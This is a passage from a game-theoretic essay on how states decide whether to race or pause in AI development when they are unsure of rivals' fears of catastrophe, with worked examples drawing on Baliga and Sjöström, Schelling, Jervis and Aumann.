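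It applies easily to catastrophic-risk beliefs. Suppose the prior stays at 0.2, but the yielding types' beliefs are spread evenly between 29 and 31 percent instead of all being exactly 30 percent. In the new equilibrium, no state randomizes. A yielding state races if it puts the risk below about 29.4 percent and pauses if it puts the risk higher. About 18 percent of yielding states race, close to the one-sixth that the formula gives. If their beliefs are spread from 25 to 35 percent, the threshold falls to about 27 percent and the share that races rises to 21 percent, again with no state randomizing.

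The argument assumes that a government cannot tell whether its rival puts the risk at 29 percent or 31, which is surely true. A state near the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing the other action, so a persuasive adviser or a change of minister could determine its choice. It is uncomfortable that such an important decision may depend on so little, but the equilibrium still holds as long as the rival cannot see these influences either.

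### A whole range of fears

Once small differences in belief can do the work of chance, it is natural to allow large ones too. Baliga and Sjöström do this by letting h, the payoff from racing alone, take any value in a range. They show that if the two states' types are independent and sufficiently spread out, a game of substitutes has only one equilibrium, and that each state follows a cutoff strategy in it. The condition is that the density of h, meaning how tightly its values bunch together, is everywhere below

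**1 / (c − d)**

The condition keeps the two states from overreacting to each other. If one state lowers its cutoff, it races more often, and the other responds by raising its own cutoff. When the density is lower, the first change affects fewer types, so the response is smaller. Below the limit, each response is smaller than the change that caused it, so the adjustments converge to a single point. The game with two types could have several equilibria because all its yielding types have the same h, which violates the condition.

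Suppose that c is 4 and d is 1, as for the yielding type before, so that c − d is 3, and that h is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 5. The density is then one-seventh, below the limit of one-third. This range can arise, for example, if a clear lead is worth 5, a catastrophe takes away 10, and a state's own project carries the risk. In that case, h falls from 5 to −2 as a state's estimate of the risk rises from 0 to 70 percent. States that put the risk below 20 percent are committed racers, those that put it above 50 percent are committed pausers, and those in between are yielding types.

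At the cutoff, racing and pausing must be equally good, so the cutoff x has to equal 3 times the probability that the rival's h is above x:

**x = 3 × (5 − x) / 7**

The solution is a threshold of 1.5. A state races if its h is above that, meaning it puts the risk of catastrophe below 35 percent. Each state races half the time, so two yielding states both race in one meeting out of four, much more often than in the game with two types.

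One can reach the same answer step by step, without guessing the equilibrium. A state knows that its rival is a committed racer with probability two-sevenths and a committed pauser with the same probability. The chance of facing a committed racer is enough to make the most fearful yielding types, those above about 41 percent, back down. The chance of facing a committed pauser is enough to make the boldest yielding types, those below about 29 percent, race. Each side can work this out about the other, so each knows that more types are now certain to race, which makes more of the fearful types back down, and that more are certain to pause, which makes more of the bold types race.

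| Step of reasoning | A state surely races if its belief is below | A state surely pauses if its belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 28.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.2% |
| Limit | 35% | 35% |

Baliga and Sjöström call this deterrence by fear. The states most worried about catastrophe back down because their rival might be committed to racing. This encourages less worried states to race, which frightens more states into backing down. As a result, two states that would both rather back down against a racing rival can make opposite choices, even if they differ only slightly in how likely they think a catastrophe is.

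The process needs a lot of uncertainty to start. If h could only lie between 0.5 and 2.5, every state would be a yielding type and everyone would know it. With no committed racer to fear, the states could return to the lopsided equilibria, in which one always races and the other always pauses. Correlation between the types has a similar effect, because a bold state then expects its rival to be bold too.

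### What a reputation for hostility is worth

In chicken, a state gains when its rival thinks it is unafraid. In the two-type game, suppose everyone believes that state A is a committed racer with probability 0.2 and state B with probability 0.4. If A is a yielding type, it pauses, because 0.4 is above the threshold. B therefore expects A to race with probability 0.2, which is below the threshold, so B races even if it is a yielding type.

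If B is the yielding type, it expects a payoff of 0.2 from this, up from −1/3 when both states had a prior of 0.2. If A is the yielding type, it always comes second and gets −1. B is more likely than not to be as frightened as A, but racing to find out would be too risky for A. The chance that both states race also rises, from 11 percent to 20 percent, because B now races whenever A is a committed racer.

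The advantage is smaller when beliefs cover a wide range, but it has the same source. Suppose both states know a clear lead is worth 6 to B and 5 to A. B then races 67.5 percent of the time, up from 50 percent, while A's rate falls to 42.5 percent. Most of B's increase comes directly from valuing the lead more, and the rest comes from knowing that A has become more cautious. Every type of B gains from A's caution, including the types that pause, since they are less likely to be left behind.

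Being known for caution encourages a rival to race. Baliga and Sjöström describe an extreme case in which one state is certainly not a committed racer and the other is certainly not a committed pauser. If the uniqueness condition holds, the first always gives way and the second always races, whatever their actual types. A government that convinced the world of its deep concern about AI would risk this outcome, unless its rival also had some reason to hold back.

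States can invest in looking unafraid. In their later bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström consider missile defences such as President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, which would have reduced the harm of a conflict to the United States. Such a system makes its owner readier to challenge the rival and less willing to concede when challenged. If actions are substitutes, both effects discourage the rival, so a state has reason to spend more on defences than the protection alone would justify. In AI, safeguards might work the same way if they reduced the harm of a mutual race only to the state that built them. A state could spend less by feigning indifference in speeches, but a rival would have less reason to believe it.

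A state can profit from its rival's fear even without hiding its own. Baliga and Sjöström retell a conversation from the Berlin crisis in which Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, but pointed out that the Americans were the ones who would have to cross a frontier. He admitted to being a yielding type but relied on having moved first.

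A more frightening technology doesn't necessarily make a race safer. In the simple game, making a mutual race more harmful lowers the threshold, so yielding states race less. But in the bargaining model, where each side also chooses how much to demand, making conflict more harmful can make it more likely, because each side expects the other to concede more to avoid it.

A hostile reputation does not deter a committed racer, and a matching type would respond to it by racing. It also loses its value if both sides acquire one, so each state would prefer to be the only one with it. If a clear lead were worth 6 to both states in the example with a range of beliefs, each would race 60 percent of the time, and the chance of a mutual race would rise from 25 percent to 36 percent. If neither state became more cautious in response to the other's hostility, each would race 64 percent of the time, so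 this caution offsets only part of the extra hostility.

A fearless state may also look irrational to its rival. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) distinguishes four ways others can perceive a leader as mad. It builds on the work of Daniel Ellsberg, who saw a departure from normal payoffs as one aspect of madness. A committed racer fits that description to a yielding state because it accepts a race that the yielding state considers ruinous. But the racer may be rational and simply think a catastrophe is unlikely.

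### When only one side is playing chicken

All these games allow for a meeting between a yielding state and a committed racer. Glenn Snyder compared chicken and the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics in a 1971 article, and he and Paul Diesing later used the name "called bluff" for a crisis in which one state has the preferences of each. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, list it as an example of an asymmetric game. The payoffs from the chicken example, with the yielding state's first in each cell, are:

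| | Committed racer races | Committed racer pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Yielding state races** | −3, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| **Yielding state pauses** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both states know these payoffs, there is only one equilibrium. The committed racer races whatever its rival does, and the yielding state, knowing this, pauses. The yielding state can threaten to race, but its rival can ignore the threat because it knows the yielding state would rather not carry it out.

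The committed racer does far better here than in a prisoner's dilemma. It gets 1, its best outcome, against a yielding state, whereas it would get −0.5 against another committed racer. Both states avoid the mutual race because the yielding state fears it, but the committed racer gets all of the benefit. Offering the committed racer a mutual pause would not help, since it prefers the outcome it already has.

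A yielding state should respond in the same way to a rival that prefers mutual racing to mutual pause. Oye calls this situation deadlock and repeats the advice that observers of a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to cooperate. The rival's preference between mutual racing and mutual pause does not affect whether the state should back down, but it determines whether there is any treaty both sides would want.

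The Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 had much the same structure as called bluff. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina in October 1908, and Russia backed Serbia's demand for compensation. But Russia was still recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and from upheaval at home, and its ally France offered little support. Austria prepared to invade Serbia, Germany demanded a plain yes or no from Russia on recognising the annexation, and Russia gave way. Its foreign minister had little doubt that Austria and Germany would fight, so in the model's terms his prior was close to 1. The fit is loose because it is hard to establish what Austria would have preferred to a war. Snyder and Diesing used sixteen case studies to test their theories, but according to *The Deterrence Project*, which makes their material available to researchers, they did not fully develop three of them, including Bosnia.

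Hidden types make a called bluff more dangerous because the yielding state doesn't know which game it is in. At a prior of 0.2, it races one-sixth of the time even when its rival is a committed racer, and each time this leads to a mutual race that it would have avoided if it had known its rival's type.

A state that has won once may also keep expecting its rival to yield after the rival has changed. In July 1914 Austria again moved against Serbia, and its leaders expected Russia only to protest. By then Russia had rearmed and had firm French support. When Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, the Austrians still did not believe it would fight, and pressed on. Historians disagree about whether Austria misjudged Russia in this way or was willing to accept a continental war from the start, and its conduct is consistent with both explanations.

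## When fear of a committed racer makes cautious states race

Doubt about a rival pushes a matching type toward racing and the yielding type from the earlier examples toward pausing. Each switches once the chance that the rival races passes one-third, so at a prior of 0.5 every matching type races and every yielding type pauses.

### The same threshold in reverse

Suppose matching types plan to pause. Only committed racers then race, so the chance of facing a racing rival equals the prior probability that the rival is a committed racer. At a prior of 0.2, a matching type expects −0.8 from pausing, because it loses 4 one time in five, and −1.2 from racing, so it pauses. At a prior of 0.5, it expects −2 from pausing and −1.5 from racing, so it races. Once the matching types race as well, every state faces a racing rival, and each matching type gets −2.

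The table compares the two games. In the assurance columns, matching types pause whenever an equilibrium allows it.

| Prior | Assurance: matching types | Assurance: chance of a mutual race | Chicken: yielding types | Chicken: chance of a mutual race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All pause | 1% | 26% race | 11% |
| 0.2 | All pause | 4% | 17% race | 11% |
| 0.3 | All pause | 9% | 5% race | 11% |
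| 0.5 | All race | 100% | All pause | 25% |

At low priors the assurance version is safer, because a matching type does not want to exploit a rival that pauses. But as the risk of facing a committed racer grows, matching types start racing, whereas yielding types withdraw. When the prior passes one-third, the chance of a mutual race in the assurance version jumps from one in nine to certainty. Just above that point, 44 percent of races are between two matching types that would both have preferred to pause together.

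The jump hurts committed racers too. At a prior of 0.2, a committed racer expects a payoff of 0.3 because most of its rivals leave it to race alone, but when everyone races it gets −0.5. A committed racer therefore gains by seeming frightened, whereas in chicken it helps to seem fearless.

A low prior makes mutual pause possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when each state is certain the other is a matching type. To pause, each state must still expect the other to do the same.

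### Why trust must run both ways

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give the threshold in a general form. They analyse the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A matching type gets a payoff of 1 if both states pause, 0 if both race, g < 1 if it races alone, and −l < 0 if it pauses alone.

If the rival is a committed racer with probability p and otherwise pauses, pausing is worth (1 − p) − pl, and racing is worth (1 − p)g. Pausing is at least as good when

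**p ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l)**

Acemoglu and Wolitzky follow the conflict literature in calling g the first-strike advantage and l the second-strike disadvantage. In an AI race, g is the value of racing while the rival holds back, and l is what a state loses if it holds back while the rival races. Both are measured against the gap between mutual pause and mutual race. Adding 2 to each payoff in the assurance example and dividing by 2 puts it on this scale, with a g of 0.5 and an l of 1. The threshold is still one-third.

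A matching type that thinks catastrophe is more likely can tolerate more doubt about its rival. The matching type in the example puts the risk at 20 percent. Its threshold would be one-sixth if it put the risk at 15 percent, and two-thirds if it put the risk at 30 percent.

A larger loss from coming second works the other way and lowers the threshold. If the loss were 7 instead of 4, the threshold would fall from one-third to one-sixth, the same effect as lowering the state's estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 15. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet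 lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

A prior above one-third is plausible for AI. In the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 49 and 62 percent of researchers fell below the 10 percent line that divides the two types. If a government thought its rival's leaders were similarly divided, its prior would be about a half. But governments may not think like researchers, and the 10 percent line comes from illustrative payoffs.

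The condition has to hold for both states. In one case from the chicken example, everyone assigns probability 0.2 to state A being a committed racer and 0.4 to state B being one. If A is a matching type, it races, because 0.4 is above its threshold. B knows this, so it races too, although its own doubts about A are small. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the same thing happens even if everyone knows that A is a matching type. B still races because it knows that A does not trust it.

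A reputation for hostility helped B in chicken, but in the assurance version the same reputation lowers a matching B's payoff from −0.8 to −2. This holds whether or not the reputation is deserved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that the prior can be either the true probability or just what the other side believes, as long as both sides know what it is.

### How a small doubt can spread

With only two types, a prior of 0.2 can be harmless. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that when states differ by degrees, a much smaller doubt can make everyone race. In the paper's game, two states each decide whether to build new weapons. The entries are one state's payoffs.

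| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | −c | μ − c |
| **State does not build** | −d | 0 |

In this model, c is a state's own cost of building, which its rival cannot see. (In the 2009 paper, c was a fixed number that both sides knew.) The gain from being the only one to build is μ, and the loss from being the only one not to build is d. A state whose cost is below μ is a committed racer. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the highest possible cost is less than d, so all other states are matching types. The two states' costs are independent, and F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is c or less.

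In the AI version of this game, "build" becomes "race", and the cost of racing is the expected loss from a catastrophe caused by the state's own project. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10, a state that puts the risk at 20 percent has a cost of 2. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 80 percent, so that costs run from 0 to 8, and let d be 10 and μ be 0.1. Committed racers are then the states that put the risk below 1 percent, and they make up 1.25 percent of the total.

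A state that puts the risk at 2 percent would pause if it were sure that its rival would, since racing would lose it 0.2 and gain it at most 0.1. But the rival has a 1.25 percent chance of being a committed racer, so the expected loss from pausing is 0.125. The expected loss from racing is about 0.101, so the state races. Its rival can work this out, and must now expect racing from states at 2 percent as well as from those below 1 percent.

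The same reasoning applies at each further step. If every state with a cost below x races, the chance of facing a racing rival is x/8. Racing is then the better choice for every state with a cost below

**0.1 + 1.2375x**

| Round of reasoning | A state races if it puts the risk below | Share of states racing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
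| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 8 | 24.4% | 30.6% |
| 11 | 50.1% | 62.6% |
| 13 | 79.0% | 98.7% |
| 14 | Any level | 100% |

After 14 rounds every state races, including those that think their own project has a nearly 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. In 97.5 percent of meetings, both states would have preferred a mutual pause. Making committed racers rarer only slows the process. If μ were 0.001, one state in 8,000 would be a committed racer, and every state would still be racing after 34 rounds. An equilibrium in which everyone pauses would exist only if μ were exactly zero.

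Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition:

**F(c) × d ≥ c, for every possible c**

The left side is what a state with cost c expects to lose by pausing if every state with a lower cost races. Under the condition, this loss is always at least the cost of racing. An even spread of costs satisfies it. In the example, F(c) is c/8, so the left side is 1.25c.

They prove by contradiction that everyone must then race. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which some states paused. There would be a cutoff cost, c\*, at which a state was indifferent between racing and pausing. At that point the cost of racing would have to equal its expected benefit:

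**c\* = F(c\*) × d + (1 − F(c\*)) × μ**

The last term is positive, so c\* would be larger than F(c\*) × d, which the multiplier condition rules out. If the two states had different cutoffs, the same argument would apply to the lower one. Baliga and Sjöström also prove a converse. If the condition fails for even one value of the cost, an equilibrium in which some states pause exists as long as μ is small enough.

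An observer could not tell this outcome from that of a prisoner's dilemma, since every state races in both. Talking does no good in a prisoner's dilemma, but Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can prevent almost all of the racing here if committed racers are rare enough.

### Schelling's burglar and Jervis's spiral

The idea that fear can feed on itself in this way comes from Thomas Schelling, who imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such expectations could lead two rational players to attack each other.

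Schelling's first answer, which also appears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), was that the two sides' fears could not build on each other, at least not gradually. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. Mutual restraint was worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being its victim −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. As long as both probabilities were below 50 percent, they did not add to each other. If either was above 50 percent, both sides attacked for certain. Schelling was looking for a gradual spiral, but he had found the same sudden jump as in the game with two types. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula also gives a threshold of 50 percent when g and l are both 0.5.

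To get the spiral, he had to let fear directly change the likelihood of an attack. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous. Armed forces can behave the same way even if nobody is nervous. A country that fears a surprise attack may tell its radar operators to act on weaker evidence. This raises the chance that it will attack because of a false alarm, so its rival has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

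Every state in Baliga and Sjöström's model chooses the action that is best for it, without nerves or faulty radar. Because costs vary, each increase in the danger changes the decision of a few more types, and the rival sees a higher probability of attack. Schelling had suggested something similar for a government that decides by vote. If its members have different thresholds for attacking, a greater danger produces more votes for attack.

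In Robert Jervis's account of the stag hunt, a hunter might leave his post because he fears that another hunter does not understand the situation, cannot control his impulses, or mistrusts a third. Voicing this suspicion makes the problem worse, because the others then expect him to leave. Unlike the hunters, states also worry that a rival that is content today may later have new leaders or new ambitions.

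Jervis found most of the same preferences in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis thought had strongly biased the analysis. The usual argument for racing, that a rival will build the technology anyway, leaves out the same possibility.

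According to Baliga and Sjöström, Jervis thought that irrationality drove the spiral, partly because the participants did not understand it. In their model, the participants understand the spiral perfectly, and each state races because it has followed the reasoning of a slightly less fearful rival. Explaining the spiral to both governments would therefore not stop it.

The July crisis of 1914 combined some of these features with those of the game of chicken. In Baliga and Sjöström's account, Russian officers thought a European war was inevitable and feared losing it if they were unprepared, which contributed to the decision to mobilise. Germany's plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could mobilise fully, so it attacked France despite Russia's assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. Russia had yielded in 1909 but may have become a matching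 type by 1914.

### How much uncertainty the spiral needs

The contagion requires states at every level of fear, so that each group is only slightly more cautious than the one before. In Andrew Kydd's earlier model of the spiral, states were either greedy or sought only security. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. The same is true in the two-type assurance game.

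A continuous range of beliefs is not enough either if few states are close to being committed racers. With the payoffs from the worked example, if 95 percent of states put the risk between 19 and 21 percent and the rest put it lower, racing could not spread to the large group. Even if all of the remaining 5 percent raced, a state at 19 percent would join them only if it thought its rival at least 18 percent likely to race. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their result requires considerable uncertainty about the exact payoffs, and that mutual pause remains an equilibrium when each state knows the other's payoffs fairly well.

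This objection carries less weight for AI than for many weapons because estimates of catastrophic risk vary widely, and the survey of researchers suggests that low estimates are common. But each government responds to the range of beliefs it thinks its rival might hold, and a good intelligence service could narrow that range considerably.

Narrowing the uncertainty about beliefs on one side can be enough to make a pause possible. Suppose everyone knows that state A puts the risk at 5 percent, while B's belief remains hidden. With the payoffs of the worked example, A can tolerate the 1.25 percent chance that B is a committed racer, so it can pause if it expects every other type of B to do the same. Those other types of B know this and can pause too. The same is true whenever A's known estimate is above about 2.2 percent. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's case, A's known good character did not help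 because A had a large doubt about B to begin with. Revealing one side's fear stops small doubts from compounding, but it does not remove a doubt that was already large enough to justify racing.

The assumption that nobody is a committed pauser matters even more. In the worked example, a state loses as much by coming second as it would in a catastrophe, which is probably unrealistic. If it lost only 7 by coming second, states that put the risk above 70 percent would pause whatever their rivals did. Knowing that such states might exist would reassure slightly less fearful states, which would then pause too, and this would in turn reassure states that were less fearful still. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a more benign spiral that counteracts the vicious one.

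When beliefs are evenly spread, the two spirals meet where the share of states that race equals the number of committed racers divided by the combined number of committed racers and committed pausers. If the loss from coming second is 7, committed pausers are ten times as common as committed racers, and 9 percent of states race. At a loss of 7.9, the two are equally common, and half of all states race. At 8 or more, there are no committed pausers, and every state races. A small change in how governments regard defeat could therefore greatly change how many of them race.

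The assurance version from earlier, with its thresholds of 10 and 40 percent, gives a less extreme result. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 60 percent, one-sixth of states are committed racers and one-third are committed pausers, so the one-third of states that put the risk below 20 percent race. Fear of committed racers thus doubles the share of states that race. All states would race if none put the risk above 40 percent.

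In this version, a state's reputation for hostility makes its rival more likely to race too. If both states know that a clear lead is worth 2 to B and still only 1 to A, B races 56 percent of the time, up from 33 percent. A's rate also rises, to 44 percent, although its preferences have not changed. The chance of a mutual race more than doubles, from 11 percent to 25 percent. A's response adds to the danger here, whereas in chicken A became more cautious when B had the stronger motive, which offset part of the danger.

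It is also doubtful that governments reason through 14 rounds. Schelling remarked that a player can estimate only as many layers of suspicion as it has time and stamina for. Three rounds of the worked example show only that about 7 percent of states are certain to race. Governments could reach the same outcome without this reasoning if they watched one another over time and each responded to a little more racing by racing a little more itself. But they would then also have time to learn what kind of rivals they faced.

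Laboratory evidence suggests that fear can at least make people attack when they have no money to gain. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which two players could strike each other over several rounds. A player who struck first was safe from then on, and the victim lost almost everything. Striking earned no money, so players who cared only about money would never have done it. Up to 80 percent of players struck anyway, although trust could also build up between players. The evidence is indirect because the game was repeated, and earlier rounds may have shaped what the players feared.

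Baliga and Sjöström assume that committed racers are rare and ask what follows. If committed racers are common, a matching type that races has judged its rival correctly. They do not claim to have shown that most conflicts start from fear of a committed racer.

### When uncertainty alone produces racing

Uncertainty alone is responsible for a race when two states would both have paused if they had known each other's fears. In these models, this requires three things:

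- Both states are matching types.
- Each state chooses before it can see what the other has done. If one moved first and the other could see its choice clearly, Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that low mistrust would rule out the equilibrium in which everyone races.
- The states would coordinate on mutual pause if they knew each other's types. Otherwise they might race in any case, simply because each expected the other to.

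The doubt itself must also take one of two forms:

- It is large on at least one side. One state gives its rival a probability of being a committed racer that is higher than (1 − g)/(1 − g + l). The other state's trust does not help, even if it is complete.
- It is small but mutual, and it spreads. Neither state knows the other's type, and the types are independent. Committed racers are possible, however rare, and committed pausers are not. There are enough states at each level of fear to satisfy F(c) × d ≥ c throughout the range. If committed pausers are possible, the spread stops partway and only some of the matching types race.

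## Shared evidence and beliefs about beliefs

In most of the examples so far, a state could infer nothing about its rival's fear from its own. But both states are estimating the danger of the same technology, so a published experiment or a serious accident would push both estimates the same way. A state that is alarmed therefore has some reason to think its rival is alarmed too. In the models' terms, the two states' types are correlated.

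Baliga and Sjöström think independent types suit uncertainty about leaders' innate attitudes to conflict, while correlated types suit a dispute over something of uncertain value, such as an oil field. Beliefs about AI catastrophe have elements of both, because temperament varies between governments but the danger is a fact common to all of them, like the amount of oil in the field.

### How correlation changes the spiral

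In the earlier arms-race example, estimates of the risk ranged evenly from 0 to 80 percent, and fear of a few committed racers led every state to race. Suppose instead that each state's estimate always falls within one percentage point of the true risk, with all errors in that range equally likely. When types were independent, a state that estimated the risk at 2 percent saw a 1.25 percent chance that its rival was a committed racer. Now it knows that its rival's estimate is between 0 and 4 percent, and the chance rises to 12.5 percent. Correlation makes the matching types with the lowest risk estimates much more afraid of their rivals.

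Shared evidence also keeps racing from spreading to the most fearful states, because the spread stops at an estimate of 50.5 percent. A state with that estimate thinks its rival is equally likely to be more or less fearful, so it expects to lose 5 whether it pauses or races. A state at 60 percent knows that its rival is also close to 60 percent, and it can pause if it expects similarly fearful rivals to pause. Universal racing is still an equilibrium, because no state in this example would pause if its rival were certain to race, but other equilibria now exist.

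Baliga and Sjöström therefore call the effect of correlation ambiguous when actions are strategic complements. Let F(s|t) be the probability that a state of type t gives to its rival's type being s or lower. F₁ is the rate at which this probability rises with s, so it measures how tightly the rival's likely types bunch together. F₂ is the rate at which it changes with t. It is zero for independent types and negative for correlated ones, because a more hostile state expects a more hostile rival. There is only one equilibrium if, everywhere,

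**F₁ + F₂ < 1 / (d − c)**

Correlation raises F₁, which makes the condition harder to meet, and lowers F₂, which makes it easier. With moderate correlation, either effect can be larger. When the two states see almost the same evidence, the sum approaches zero and there is again a single equilibrium, provided that both committed racers and committed pausers are possible.

That last case is called a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993, in a model where players observe a common fact with a little error. They showed that as the error vanishes, the players coordinate on the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the assurance version of the AI race, a state at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to be above or below the cutoff, so its net gain from racing is h + 3 × 0.5. This is zero when h is −1.5, which corresponds to a catastrophic-risk belief of 25 percent.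 The table compares this case with independent beliefs, using a range from 0 to 60 percent for both.

| | Independent beliefs | Nearly identical beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A state races if it puts the risk below | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of a mutual race | 11% | 42% |
| Chance that only one state races | 44% | Close to 0% |
| Chance of a mutual pause | 44% | 58% |

Shared evidence nearly eliminates outcomes in which one state races and the other holds back. It becomes more common for both to race and for both to hold back. But matching types with risk estimates between 10 and 25 percent all race, even those certain that their rival is also a matching type. A state at 20 percent worries that a rival at 19 will race because that rival worries about one at 18, and so on down to the committed racers below 10.

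Baliga and Sjöström doubt that vanishing error describes many real conflicts, because it makes each side very sure of the other's payoffs. Governments' estimates of AI risk are probably related but not nearly identical, and in that case the theory often can't predict which equilibrium will occur.

### Who yields when both are alarmed

In chicken, correlation between estimates removes the process that singled out one equilibrium. In the earlier example, a clear lead is worth 5 and estimates range from 0 to 70 percent. States that put the risk between about 41 and 50 percent backed down because their rival might be a committed racer, meaning one that put the risk below 20 percent. If every estimate is instead within three points of the truth, a state at 45 percent knows that its rival is between 39 and 51 percent and cannot be a committed racer, so it loses that reason to back down. Similarly,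 a state at 25 percent knows that its rival is not a committed pauser, so it loses its reason to race.

Over most of the middle of the range, both states are yielding types and know it, so they are playing the ordinary game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström prove that several equilibria exist whenever the errors are smaller than (c − d)/8, or 3.75 percentage points in this example. In one of them, A races unless it is a committed pauser, and B races only if it is a committed racer. In another, they swap roles.

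In a third, stranger equilibrium, A races if it puts the risk below 35 percent. B races below 20 percent, pauses between 20 and 35, and races again between 35 and 50. B races at these higher estimates because the evidence that raised its own estimate has probably also led A to pause.

A small difference in how much A and B value a clear lead can determine which one races, if both know about it. With errors of up to three points, if a clear lead is worth just over 0.6 more to B than to A, there is only one equilibrium, in which B races unless it is a committed pauser and A gives way unless it is a committed racer. When beliefs were independent, a larger difference had a much milder effect. So if two governments shared their evidence and became equally alarmed, a slight and well-known difference in ambition could determine which of them held back.

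### Differences of taste and differences of evidence

In these examples, a state uses its own alarm to predict its rival's behaviour. It might also use its rival's alarm to learn about the danger, but whether this makes sense depends on why the rival is alarmed. If the rival simply minds a catastrophe more, its alarm is not evidence about AI. Economists call this case private values. If the rival has run experiments or suffered accidents that it has kept secret, its alarm gives the state a reason to be concerned too, a case economists call common values.

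Suppose the risk from racing is either 40 percent or zero, and both states initially think these equally likely, so each estimates the risk at 20 percent. Each then runs a secret test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. An alarming result raises a state's estimate to 32 percent, and a reassuring one lowers it to 8 percent.

| Combined results of the two tests | How often this happens | Estimate if both states know both results |
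|---|---|---|
| Both alarming | 34% | 38% |
| One of each | 32% | 20% |
| Both reassuring | 34% | 2% |

In the assurance version, a state that estimates the risk of catastrophe at 8 percent is a committed racer. If it learns that its rival's test was alarming, its estimate rises to 20 percent and it becomes a matching type. If the rival's concern reflected only its preferences, the state would stay at 8 percent and race. Under private values, a credible expression of fear can reassure a rival that already wants to pause, and under common values it can also change what the rival wants. A rival's evident calm should likewise make an alarmed state somewhat less alarmed.

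Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of some event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal, even if the people have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In the example, if the two states knew each other's estimates of 8 and 32 percent, each could work out the other's test result, and both would move to 20 percent.

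The theorem's premises are hard for governments to meet. Two states may have started from different assumptions about how technology behaves, and the same evidence can then leave them disagreeing indefinitely. AI researchers have published estimates for years and still disagree widely, which suggests that much of their disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. A government's estimate of the risk is also hard for others to observe. The government may exaggerate its estimate to frighten its rival into pausing, or it may have no single estimate if its ministries disagree. The theorem also concerns only probabilities, so two states could agree exactly on the risk and still differ over how much they would mind a catastrophe or a defeat.

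### When both are concerned and both race

Suppose two states in the assurance version both put the risk at 20 percent, so both are matching types. Each believes there is a 40 percent chance that the other is a committed racer. That is above their threshold of one-third, so both race, although both would have preferred a mutual pause.

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Scott Plous concluded that the nuclear arms race between the superpowers might fit what he called a perceptual dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides see the same payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a perceptual dilemma they see different payoffs and neither sees them correctly. Plous drew on a survey of the United States Senate and of "surrogate" Soviet political elites, people standing in for Soviet leaders, and on a review of both governments' declarations. His data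 suggested that each side most wanted both to disarm but believed that the other most wanted to be the only one armed.

This differs from the models built on a shared prior, because each side overestimates the other's hostility and better information alone could in principle end the race. The evidence is weaker for the Soviet side, since it comes from stand-ins who may not share the leaders' preferences. The evidence from the senators is also limited, because they had little to lose by telling a researcher that they favoured disarmament. Public declarations are a poor guide to what a government would do if its rival disarmed.

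In a later experiment, Plous (1987) compared a strategy that matched the other side's moves with one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched them. Players in a perceptual dilemma already want to cooperate, so an unprompted concession could correct the mistaken view that keeps them from doing so. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the other side would gain by exploiting the concession.

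Correcting the mistake may still not prevent a race. Suppose that each of the two states at 20 percent learns from its spies that the other is a matching type. A knows that B is concerned, but not whether B has learned the same about A. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is still in doubt and will race, A expects −1.6 from pausing and −1.4 from racing. A therefore races, and B may do the same for the same reason, even though both know that both are concerned. More spying could remove this doubt but leave another one level higher, about whether B knows that A knows.

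The chain continues only if the doubt is large enough at each level. If A had put the chance of B racing at 30 percent, pausing would have been worth −1.2 and racing −1.3, and A would have paused.

### A small error with no safe level of evidence

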